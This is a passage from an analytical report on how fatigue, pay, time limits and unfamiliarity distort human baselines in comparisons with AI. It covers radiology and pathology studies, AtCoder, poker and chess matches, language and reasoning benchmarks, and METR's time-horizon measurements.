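Any error count that depends on another person noticing the error has the same weakness. The rate also depends on what counts as an error, as shown by correction rates of over 20% in Shanghai and discrepancy rates below 0.3% elsewhere. Day and night rates from one hospital are worth comparing with each other, but neither should be used as the error rate of radiologists in general. To compare an AI system with radiologists on a night shift, researchers would need to check both against the patients' eventual diagnoses.

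### The laboratory effect

Even without tiredness, experts may perform differently in a study than in real service, a difference called the *laboratory effect*. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms that they had assessed in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic, and they also differed less from one another there. On this evidence, an algorithm could outperform radiologists in a laboratory study without being better than they are at work.

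Later studies disagree about the direction of the effect. In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) had ten Australian experts each reread 200 cases from their own past work. The experts' test decisions agreed fairly well with their original clinical decisions, and their overall scores were slightly higher in the test. Soh and colleagues point out that clinicians in some earlier studies had extra images or computer assistance in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which could have made it look as if the laboratory setting itself affected their performance.

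But the way they chose the cases could have caused the result. For each expert, they aimed to include ten cancers that the expert had found and ten that the expert had missed, which set the clinical sensitivity at 50%. Anyone who rereads a set with so many past mistakes is likely to get some of them right the second time by luck alone. For the same reason, a set made up mainly of cancers that clinicians caught makes the clinic look better. Both kinds of comparison are unreliable unless researchers choose the cases without regard to the clinicians' original decisions.

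A larger American study also found no loss of sensitivity in the laboratory. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) tested 83 radiologists on sets of 109 mammograms. Sensitivity ranged from 72% to 83% across the sets, almost the same as when clinicians, mostly different ones, first read the images. Specificity was 62% to 69% in the test and 47% to 62% in the clinic. The low clinical figures suggest that the sets contained unusually many healthy women whom clinicians had recalled, so chance could again have favoured the second reading.

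Test scores were also a poor guide to performance at work. In test sets with 15 cancers, the correlation between a radiologist's sensitivity in the test and in practice was at most 0.46, and in sets with 30 it was close to zero. The correlation is weak partly because of statistical noise, since some radiologists had seen as few as ten cancers in practice. Still, a researcher who picks the top scorers from a reader study to represent the best clinicians may be picking the wrong people.

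Where people take a test may matter less than the fact that it is a test. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of mammogram sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant overall difference. A reader study held in a hospital still puts no patient at risk, so it may not recreate the conditions of ordinary work.

### Pathologists with and without a time limit

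CAMELYON16, one of the best-known early comparisons between doctors and AI, gave its experts very different amounts of time. The competition ran in 2015 and 2016 and asked research teams to build algorithms that detect breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue. *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) calls it the first major competition to use digital images of whole slides. The test had 129 slides, 49 of them with cancer. When a slide was difficult or looked free of cancer, the organisers applied a stain that makes cancer cells easier to see, so that they could establish the right answer.

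Eleven Dutch pathologists (doctors who diagnose disease from tissue) examined the slides with a flexible limit of two hours, or less than a minute per slide. The organisers set this limit to imitate routine work, after trials with four other pathologists. Another pathologist had no limit and took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide.

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven pathologists with a two-hour limit (average) | 0.810 | 62.8% | 98.5% |
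| One pathologist without a limit | 0.966 | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| Best algorithm | 0.994 | – | – |

The best algorithm scored 0.184 higher than the time-limited group and 0.028 higher than the unhurried pathologist, so changing the human baseline removed about 85% of its lead. Seven of the 32 algorithms did significantly better than the time-limited group, but the confidence intervals of the best algorithm and the unhurried pathologist overlapped.

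The hurried pathologists mostly missed very small tumours. They found 93% of the cancers that were at least 2 millimetres across, but only 38% when all the tumours on a slide were smaller than that. Specificity was almost the same with and without the time limit, so the hurried pathologists weren't calling healthy tissue cancerous much more often. They seem to have run out of time to search each slide thoroughly.

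We can't attribute the whole difference to time, because the unhurried pathologist also worked under different conditions. That pathologist viewed digital images at high magnification and had to mark every tumour, while the others used glass slides and a microscope and only had to say whether each slide contained cancer. The unhurried result also comes from one person, who may have been better than the group's average. A cleaner experiment would have tested the same pathologists with and without time pressure, using different but equally difficult slides each time.

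The comparison supports the claim that the best algorithms of 2016 were more accurate than pathologists who spent about a minute on each slide. It doesn't establish that they beat pathologists at their best, since the only evidence is a small and uncertain lead over one person. It also doesn't show whether they would have beaten the diagnostic service patients received. Dutch laboratories had to use the special stain on any slide that looked clear, and they examined several sections of each lymph node. The pathologists in the study had one section per patient and no special stain, so some of the small tumours they missed would probably have been found in a real hospital.

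## Public contests between people and machines

When an expert plays a machine in public, the human baseline is often one person's performance on one day. The expert usually has a reputation to defend and money to win, so exhaustion and nerves are usually more plausible explanations for a loss than low effort. A single contest can show that a machine is able to beat an expert without showing why the expert lost.

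### A tired winner and a wide margin

AtCoder, a Japanese programming platform, invites some of the world's best competitive programmers to its annual World Tour Finals. In the 2025 heuristic final, contestants had ten hours to find the best solution they could to one optimisation problem that was too hard to solve exactly. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak scored about 1.81 trillion points and an OpenAI model about 1.65 trillion, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). His lead was about 9.5%.

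Dębiak was extremely tired and estimated that he had slept ten hours in three days (ITC.ua, 2025). The model led for most of the contest (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026), but he overtook it at the last moment (The Decoder, *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*), when he was presumably most tired.

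Correcting for fatigue would not change the finding that Dębiak beat the model. The model's lead, *G*, was negative, and adding back any points he lost to tiredness would make it more negative. But the model beat all the other human finalists, who may have been tired too, so we can't tell from this contest how many of them would have beaten it when rested.

At the 2026 finals, by contrast, OpenAI's system won the heuristic contest, which now lasted two days. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) barred submissions between 10 pm and 8 am, which gave people less reason to stay up all night.

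The algorithm contest was held the next day and allowed seven hours for five problems with exact solutions. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human solved problems C and E, which AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists at 1,500 and 2,500 points. Those two problems account for the whole gap, so the 12 human finalists would still have scored 4,300 if they had pooled their correct solutions.

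Tiredness is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, especially since it opened early. The system solved three problems quickly, and after two hours no human had solved more than one. Anyone who had also competed in the two-day contest may have started tired, but their tiredness would have to explain why all 12 finalists failed on the same two problems. Machines also don't need a very long contest to win. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has reported that its agent won a four-hour AtCoder contest against 804 people.

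The 2025 heuristic final and the 2026 algorithm final tested different skills with different scoring systems, so the change from a 9.5% human lead to a 4,000-point machine lead doesn't measure a year's progress.

### Two poker studies with different stakes

Two machines beat professional poker players within a few weeks of each other, in studies with very different incentives. Both played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which each player has two hidden cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers measure the results in thousandths of a *big blind* (the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand) won or lost per hand. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 sizeable, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

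*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play online against its program. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, with up to four games open at once. The top three would receive 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Averaged over all 33 players, the prize money was 265 Canadian dollars each, for roughly 37 hours of play if they played the 3,000 hands one at a time at the average pace.

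Only 11 players finished, one of them after the deadline. Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack won by 486 units after an adjustment for luck. The finishers lost an average of 394, while the published individual results imply that the 22 others lost about 742, almost as much as if they had folded every hand.

With only three prizes, players who were losing badly had little reason to concentrate or continue. Weaker players would also lose more and give up sooner, however careful they were, so the gap in results between finishers and non-finishers doesn't measure the effect of low effort. Two finishers lost about 1,000 units per hand, so finishing doesn't prove good play. The researchers ranked players by their luck-adjusted results, which at least discouraged wild gambling.

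The three prizewinners lost 70, 126 and 139 units, an average of 112. They had the most reason to keep trying, and DeepStack still came out ahead, although its lead over the best of them was not statistically significant. Choosing players by their results makes them look somewhat better than they are. Even so, 112 is probably a better estimate than 486 of DeepStack's lead over skilled, motivated professionals.

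The other program, Libratus, played four specialists in this form of poker at a Pittsburgh casino in January 2017. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days for a prize pool of $200,000. Libratus won by 147 units per hand, Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the organisers divided the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each player did than the worst of the four.

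If the four players had lost $100,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $600,000, the first three would have beaten the worst by $500,000, $400,000 and $300,000. They would have received $50,000, $40,000 and $30,000 on top of the guarantee, and the fourth would have received nothing extra. Their pay would have been the same if everyone had lost another $200,000, so the scheme rewarded each player for beating the others, not Libratus. Still, anyone above last place could gain from every chip saved, which gave most of the group a reason to keep trying even when the match was hopeless. The scheme also gave the players a reason to keep good ideas to themselves, but they met every evening to plan strategy together.

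Those meetings cut into their sleep. The organisers had scheduled play from 11 am to 7 pm, according to Fortune (2017). But Aupperlee (2017) reports in *No bluff* that the players sometimes worked 12 hours a day, often finishing after 10 pm, and then studied the day's hands. One player, Daniel McAulay, called fatigue a factor but said he didn't want to make excuses.

We can look for signs of fatigue in the running score. The table combines figures from *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017), *The poker-playing AI is getting smarter and the humans are getting tired* (The Verge Today) and *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* (Carnegie Mellon University). The last two rows are approximate because The Verge Today gave round numbers.

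| Part of the match | Libratus's gain | Units per hand |
|---|---|---|
| First 49,240 hands | $459,154 | 93 |
| Next 31,000 or so | about $290,000 | about 95 |
| Last 40,000 or so | about $1,020,000 | about 250 |

The professionals lost much faster in the last third of the match, as we would expect if they were tired. But Libratus was also improving, because every night it worked out better responses to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most and added them to its strategy for the next day. We also can't rule out luck. The significance level that Brown and Sandholm report implies a standard error of about 40 units for the whole match, so the late increase in the professionals' rate of loss falls just short of statistical significance.

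Counting only the early hands, when the players were fresher, doesn't give a clear result either. By the same calculation, a lead of 93 units over 49,240 hands isn't statistically significant. Luck has such a large effect in poker that a fair test needs many hands, and playing them makes people tired. Moravčík and colleagues partly avoided this problem with their luck adjustment, which removes much of the effect of the cards by estimating what each hand was worth. It reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so they needed only about one forty-fourth as many hands for the same precision.

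The two teams disagreed about whose opponents made the better baseline. Tuomas Sandholm said his were stronger players. Michael Bowling, who led the DeepStack group, accepted this but questioned whether people are at their best after nearly a month of continuous play, according to Financial Advisor. DeepStack's larger margin isn't evidence that it was the better program, because its opponents, though fresher, were not specialists and most had little money at stake.

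### Kasparov against Deep Blue

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. According to Sports Illustrated (1997), he said his biggest mistake was accepting IBM's conditions, which included games on consecutive days and no access to the machine's logs. Games began at 3 pm and could last until 10 pm. The dates below come from the United States Chess Federation (1997).

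| Game | Date | Day before | Kasparov's colour | Kasparov's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 May | No game | White | Won |
| 2 | 4 May | Game 1 | Black | Lost |
| 3 | 6 May | Rest | White | Drew |
| 4 | 7 May | Game 3 | Black | Drew |
| 5 | 10 May | Rest (second day) | White | Drew |
| 6 | 11 May | Game 5 | Black | Lost |

Kasparov scored two points out of three after a day without a game and half a point out of three when he had played the day before. These scores are weak evidence for his complaint because he had White in every game after a rest and Black in every other game, so we can't separate the effect of tiredness from the disadvantage of moving second. White's usual advantage would explain only about 0.4 points of the 1.5-point difference, but with six games chance could easily explain the rest.

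Kasparov's choice of openings also mattered. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, point out that he lost both games playing openings he seldom used as Black, trying to find positions that computers handle badly.

Deep Blue's speed gave it an advantage regardless of Kasparov's condition. Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves, an average of three minutes per move, in which Deep Blue could evaluate about 36 billion positions. Kasparov ran short of time in game 4 and drew an endgame that had looked winning. The match rules, which Yergin (2005) reproduces in *A Blast from the past*, gave him five extra minutes if a mistake by Deep Blue's operator or a repair in the hall disturbed his concentration. The only allowance for tiredness was the scheduled rest days.

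Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue was so close that his mental and physical state could well have decided it. He resigned game 2, and chess players on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw. That draw would have made the final score 3–3, and if he had also drawn game 6, he would have won the match.

Kasparov's state may have had more to do with despair than with fatigue. He had two days off before game 5, yet Schaeffer and Plaat thought his play lacked energy. He later wrote that game 2 had left "a scar in my memory" and kept him from concentrating fully. Weber (1997) reported in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* that after game 6 he said he had lost his fighting spirit. Rest doesn't necessarily cure demoralisation, and the machine's strong play had helped to cause his. Excusing every loss of spirit that comes from being outplayed would remove part of the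 machine's advantage from the comparison.

Even the blunder that ended the match has two explanations. Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on move seven of game 6 and resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two familiar moves in the wrong order, which a tired person might do. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* gives another account, that he was deliberately gambling on how the machine would reply. If so, he misjudged his opponent rather than losing concentration.

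### Kramnik's missed mate

In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, played a six-game match against the program Deep Fritz in Bonn. In the second game he moved his queen to e3 and overlooked that the program could checkmate him on the next move. Most club players would see such a threat, so this was a failure of performance rather than competence.

Kramnik said he had not felt tired, had checked his calculations repeatedly and couldn't explain the mistake. People can misjudge their own tiredness, so his account doesn't rule out fatigue. But the checkmate pattern was unusual, with a knight on f8 protecting the queen on h7, and an expert who relies on recognising familiar patterns might miss it even when fresh.

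Deep Fritz won the match 4–2. If Kramnik had drawn the second game, as he could have, and the other results had stayed the same, he would still have lost by a point. But losing the second game may have affected the last one. He was a point behind before it, so he chose a sharp opening as Black to play for a win, and lost. With the scores level, he could have played more safely.

### Fan Hui's formal and informal games

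In October 2015 Fan Hui, the European champion at the board game Go, played ten games against AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Five were formal games, in which each side had an hour of thinking time followed by three 30-second periods. The other five were informal and had only the 30-second periods. Fan chose the time limits in advance. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2.

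Fan therefore did better when he had less time and less to lose. Nerves in the formal games could explain this, but AlphaGo also had less time to search in the informal games, and that may have hurt it more than the shorter time hurt Fan. The difference may just as easily be chance. If his two wins had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have come in informal games 22% of the time.

Which explanation is right doesn't affect the claim that AlphaGo could beat a European champion in serious games, but it does affect estimates of how much better AlphaGo was. Fan lost every formal game but won two of the ten games overall. Five months later, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. That result made the general verdict on AlphaGo much safer, but it doesn't explain why Fan did better in the informal games, because the program had changed.

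### Telling fatigue from being outplayed

A losing expert's report of being tired is weak evidence that fatigue caused the loss, because an expert who was outplayed may also feel worn out afterwards. When the gap appears is more informative. If the machine pulls ahead in the first hour, fatigue is probably not the reason.

An analyst could also score the loser's moves with a chess engine and compare them with moves the same player made in similar positions when rested. If the loser played as accurately as usual, the opponent was probably just better. If the loser played much worse, something was wrong, although the cause could be fear, time pressure or illness instead of fatigue. Kramnik's blunder would stand out in such an analysis, but its cause would still be unknown.

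A human player's risk of collapse belongs in the baseline if the claim is about who wins matches, but it is a confound if the claim is about who understands chess better. Frederic Friedel, one of Kasparov's assistants in 1997, predicted in Sports Illustrated that Kasparov would go on understanding more about chess than the computer but would lose anyway because he would make mistakes. Kasparov took a similar view after a later match against the program Junior. "The machine will never collapse, but a human can never be so sure," he said, according to FIDE's *Garry Kasparov Post Match Press Conference*.

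To measure how much fatigue weakens a player, organisers would have to keep the machine unchanged, decide at random which games follow a rest day, and balance the colours. They would also need far more games than any famous match has had. If tiredness lowered a player's strength by 100 rating points, the expected score against an equal opponent would fall from 50% to 36%. With about half the games drawn, organisers would need roughly 100 rested games and 100 tired ones for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. After 1997 Kasparov asked for ten games against Deep Blue, one every second day. IBM never played the rematch, and ten games would have been too few to test whether tiredness explained his loss.

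## How AI benchmarks have recruited, paid and timed their human participants

Most human baselines come from people, such as online workers, students and contractors, with much less at stake than Kasparov, who was playing for a world title and a great deal of money. Their pay, time limits and bonus conditions can all affect the result.

### Online workers, science experts and a mathematics contest

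SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks released in 2019, has a human baseline of 89.8 points. In January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model beat it with 90.3. Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that pay for the people who produced the human scores ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour.

The overall score is an average across eight tasks, so if weak effort had lowered people's score on just one of them by four points, the average would have dropped by half a point, which was DeBERTa's entire lead. We don't know that the worst-paid workers tried less hard, and the pay experiments described earlier suggest that a modest raise often changes little, but even a slight improvement in human scores could have erased that lead.

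LeGris and colleagues (2024) were more careful about what their averages meant. Their study, H-ARC, tested 1,729 online participants on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Participants averaged 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the harder evaluation puzzles. The study says these averages describe online workers at the rate it paid, which is a much narrower claim than "human performance". For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one participant found the answer within three attempts. A model that solved 85% of the puzzles would be well ahead of the average worker but would still fail many that some worker had solved.

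Researchers can check how hard online workers try by testing other people under supervision. Musker and colleagues, who compared people with language models on analogies, tested both an online group and an in-person group. A gap between such groups wouldn't necessarily come from effort, because people who come to a laboratory may also differ from online workers in education or interest.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives an unusual estimate of how many points knowledgeable people lose to slips. Rein and colleagues (2023) found that experts who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. A model that scored 70% would therefore be above the experts' original score but below their corrected one. The 74% is probably generous, because a mistake is easier to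 recognise after seeing the right answer. A fair comparison would also give the model the same allowance.

Skilled people from other fields scored only 34% on GPQA, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. Indifferent participants rarely spend that long, so low effort probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI ran a contest in which teams of four or five people had four and a half hours to solve 23 of them. The average team solved 19%, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%. Each problem was worth 4.3 percentage points, so one careless mistake by a tired team in the last hour would have lowered its score by more than the model's lead over the average team.

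Newer models have made some of these close comparisons obsolete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later ARC benchmark made of interactive environments. A perfect human score would be only 2 and 0.1 points higher, respectively, so correcting for fatigue or pay could not put people far ahead of the model, though it could still matter for a claim about speed.

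### Measuring AI in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and uses these times to estimate how long a task can be before an AI system fails half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls this length the system's *50% time horizon*. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes people two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

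The calculation assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the human time *t* as follows:

*P*(success) = *σ*(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)).

The function *σ* converts any number into a probability, and *σ*(0) is 50%. The number *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. If *t* equals *h*, the difference between the logarithms is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. METR knows *t* for each task and whether the model succeeded, so it looks for the *h* and *β* that best fit the results.

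An error in the human times therefore becomes an error in the AI's score. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, on three sets of tasks. The set with the shortest tasks consists of single steps, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers longer jobs in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research.

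| | Single-step tasks | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours |
| People tested | METR employees | Outside professionals | Outside professionals |
| Goal | Give the right answer | Reach a target score | Get the highest score possible in 8 hours |
| Bonuses | None described | For success, and for finishing faster than others | Same incentives as HCAST |
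| AI tools | Not described | Some tools forbidden | Allowed |
| Attempts that count | Successful ones | Successful ones | Those lasting 7 to 9 hours |
| Use of the human result | Sets the task's length | Sets the task's length | Sets the score that an AI must reach |

The outside professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, so the professionals knew that someone might watch them work. In these respects the baseline is much better than one from anonymous workers on a flat fee. But Kwa and colleagues describe what earned a bonus without giving its size, the hourly rate or any schedule of breaks, so readers of the paper can't easily judge how tired or motivated people were in the later hours.

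### How slow work raises an AI's score

Suppose tiredness makes people 20% slower, so a task that would take a rested professional 100 minutes is recorded as taking 120. If a model succeeds on that task half the time, its horizon rises from 100 minutes to 120, although the model hasn't changed. A slowdown of 20% on every task would raise every model's horizon by 20%.

METR also uses horizons to estimate how fast AI is improving, and a uniform slowdown wouldn't affect that estimate. If two models have true horizons of one and two hours, the slowdown would make them 1.2 and 2.4 hours, and the better model's horizon would still be twice as long.

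Fatigue probably slows people by a larger percentage on longer tasks, since they have more time to tire. For example, it might add nothing to the time a one-hour task takes and 25% to the time an eight-hour task takes. If AI horizons really double every seven months, they grow from one hour to eight in 21 months. In the data they would appear to grow from one hour to ten in that time, which is about 3.3 doublings, or one every 6.3 months, so progress would look about 10% faster than it was.

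People also lose time for reasons other than fatigue. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. This lost time makes short tasks look longer, much as an unfamiliar format lowers people's scores early in a test. Practice with the format, unlike rest, would reduce it.

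In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took them two, although difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time outside this range. Time spent reading instructions may help to explain this odd result, because if it takes up much of a ten-minute attempt, the length of the attempt is a poor measure of how hard the work is. Whatever the explanation, a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both horizons have become ten times longer.

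### How giving up lowers it

METR wanted successful attempts it could time, and its bonuses rewarded people for producing them quickly. Someone who got stuck could often earn more by submitting a guess or quitting and starting another task. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench counted as successful, and METR excluded the failures when calculating how long tasks take.

Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in three and four hours. The other two quit after two hours but would have needed nine and ten. METR combines times with the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, so the two successful times give √(3 × 4) ≈ 3.5 hours. If all four had finished, the mean would have been the fourth root of 3 × 4 × 9 × 10, or about 5.7 hours. Leaving out the people who quit makes the task look shorter, so a model that can complete it looks less capable.

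METR excluded failures because, as Kwa and colleagues report, many people lacked the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, possibly interruptions or boredom. Some quit tasks that seemed within their abilities. If someone gives up after two hours because of a phone call, we can't conclude that the task would take a focused person longer than two hours.

Another option is to treat a failure after two hours as evidence that the task takes more than two hours, as medical researchers do with patients who leave a study early. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for failed attempts and found that AI horizons rose by 28–47%. This correction is probably too large if many people quit out of boredom, and too small if they quit because they could see that the task would take much longer. The doubling time changed by less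 than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the bias affects estimates of a particular model's horizon much more than estimates of the speed of progress.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, long tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, and AI progress would look slower than it is. Fatigue on long tasks would have the opposite effect, so the two effects might partly cancel out.

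### A human horizon of an hour and a half

METR calculated a horizon for people in the same way as for a model, by finding the task length at which half of human attempts succeed. The result was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task.

Taken literally, this would mean AI had overtaken skilled professionals by the spring of 2025, since OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues reject that conclusion because they think the study's incentives gave people no reason to persist on long tasks, which made the human figure artificially low. If the true human horizon was near eight hours, o3 was far behind the professionals.

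This is one of the clearest cases in which the way researchers paid people could reverse a conclusion about AI. A bonus for quick successes was sensible for measuring how long a task takes someone who can do it, but bad for measuring how often skilled people can do it at all, because that depends on them persisting when they get stuck.

### Contractors and people who know the code

A lack of background knowledge is a much bigger problem than tiredness or boredom. Kwa and colleagues timed maintainers and outside contractors on some real issues from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the METR staff who maintained the project. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both produced an acceptable solution. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's work still needed changes.

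The contractors were competent, but they didn't know the project, and some had to look up tools that the maintainers used every day. The AI systems of the time did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

If the same ratio held for longer work, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to tasks that take an experienced maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. This is a rough illustration, because the ratio comes from only four issues in one project. Still, even the low end of the ratio, a factor of five, is much larger than the bigger fatigue effects described earlier, such as night-shift radiologists taking 36 seconds per case instead of 25. For judging whether AI can replace experienced staff, METR's choice of whom to time is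 therefore a bigger concern than how tired those people were.

Estimates of task times have a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified, another programming benchmark, contains real problems from open-source projects. Annotators labelled each one with the time it should take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. When METR timed its own contractors on four problems labelled "less than 15 minutes", they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, but on two problems labelled one to four hours, they took between two and three hours.

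So the labels seem much too low for easy tasks, at least for people new to the code, and about right for harder ones. This makes weaker models look worse than they are and exaggerates progress. AI horizons doubled about every 70 days with the annotators' labels, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the labels may explain the difference.

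The main biases in METR's human times pull in both directions:

| Feature of the human data | Measured task length | AI's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| People work slowly because they are tired or new to the format | Too long | Too high |
| Contractors don't know the project as its maintainers do | 5 to 18 times the maintainers' | Too high, if the claim is about maintainers |
| Bonuses reward people for rushing | Too short, if the claim is about ordinary work | Too low |
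| METR leaves out failed attempts | Too short | Too low; including them adds 28–47% |

We can't just add these effects together. For example, a speed bonus makes some people work faster and others quit, so the last two rows overlap. The contractors' times may also include some slowing from fatigue.

In a 2026 note on its methods, METR estimates that different conventions for human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would increase human times across METR's tasks by about 25%, which alone could change horizons by about that much. If two people take one hour and four hours, for example, their geometric mean is two hours and their ordinary average is 2.5. Neither average is wrong, but the ordinary one gives more weight to very slow attempts, including any by people who were exhausted or distracted.

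### Horizons longer than a working day

Since 2025, AI time horizons have grown so long that the human data can barely measure them. The 2026 note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

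Including failed human attempts would raise METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between 15 and 18. That is a large correction, but the estimate's confidence interval is much wider, mainly because METR had too few long tasks. Better human data would make the estimate more accurate, but it would still be imprecise.

In November 2026 METR published a new analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It used a larger set of tasks, some of which should take people far longer than the original ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That rate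 is equivalent to about tenfold growth per year, which matches an earlier estimate in *METR Time Horizons*.

The best models now outperform METR's professionals on software work of this kind, even though the professionals had eight hours for each task. Whether o3 had passed a badly measured human horizon in 2025 no longer matters much for today's models. People still do better when a task calls for judgement and no program can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

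Measuring how long people take on such long tasks is much harder. METR acknowledged in a 2026 note that most of its longer tasks have no human baseline, and Cotra says that their completion times are more often guessed than measured. This is partly because METR's original professionals could earn money for at most eight hours on a task. Fatigue and boredom don't affect these guesses, because nobody did the work, but the guesses may be wrong for other reasons, as the SWE-bench labels were.

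Measuring human completion times properly would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, whereas GPQA cost about a hundred thousand. At $143.61 an hour, the rate Kwa and colleagues use for a Google engineer, 3,200 hours would cost about $460,000. If half the attempts failed, as in METR's earlier data, getting two successes per task could cost up to twice that.

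Fatigue also works differently in a 32-hour task, because nobody finishes it in one sitting. People sleep between sessions, forget some details and perhaps think of better approaches while away from the task. If METR counts only working hours, it leaves out the thinking people do between sessions, which would make the task look shorter and lower the AI's time horizon. Someone who works on the task after a full day at another job might be slower than usual, which would make the task look longer and raise the horizon.

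### People and AI with two, eight and thirty-two hours

RE-Bench comes closest to testing how people and AI use extra time. Wijk and colleagues (2024) compared human experts with the best AI systems of 2024 under three time budgets. With two hours per problem, the best AI system scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the AI.

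People appeared to have more stamina than the AI systems, and the eight-hour result partly supports this. People may well have been tired by the last few hours, but they overtook an AI system that had been far ahead, so they must have gained more from the extra time than they lost to tiredness.

The 32-hour result combines the time from several separate attempts and counts only the best one, so it does not measure stamina. Four experts working eight hours each would reach that total without anyone working past the end of an ordinary day. The human advantage in this case came from different people trying different ideas. One expert working for 32 hours with little sleep could have done much worse.

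The two-hour result may also understate people's ability. METR had asked them for the best score they could get in eight hours, so it made sense to read and plan first. A person with a two-hour deadline would probably have skipped some of this and tried for a quick improvement.

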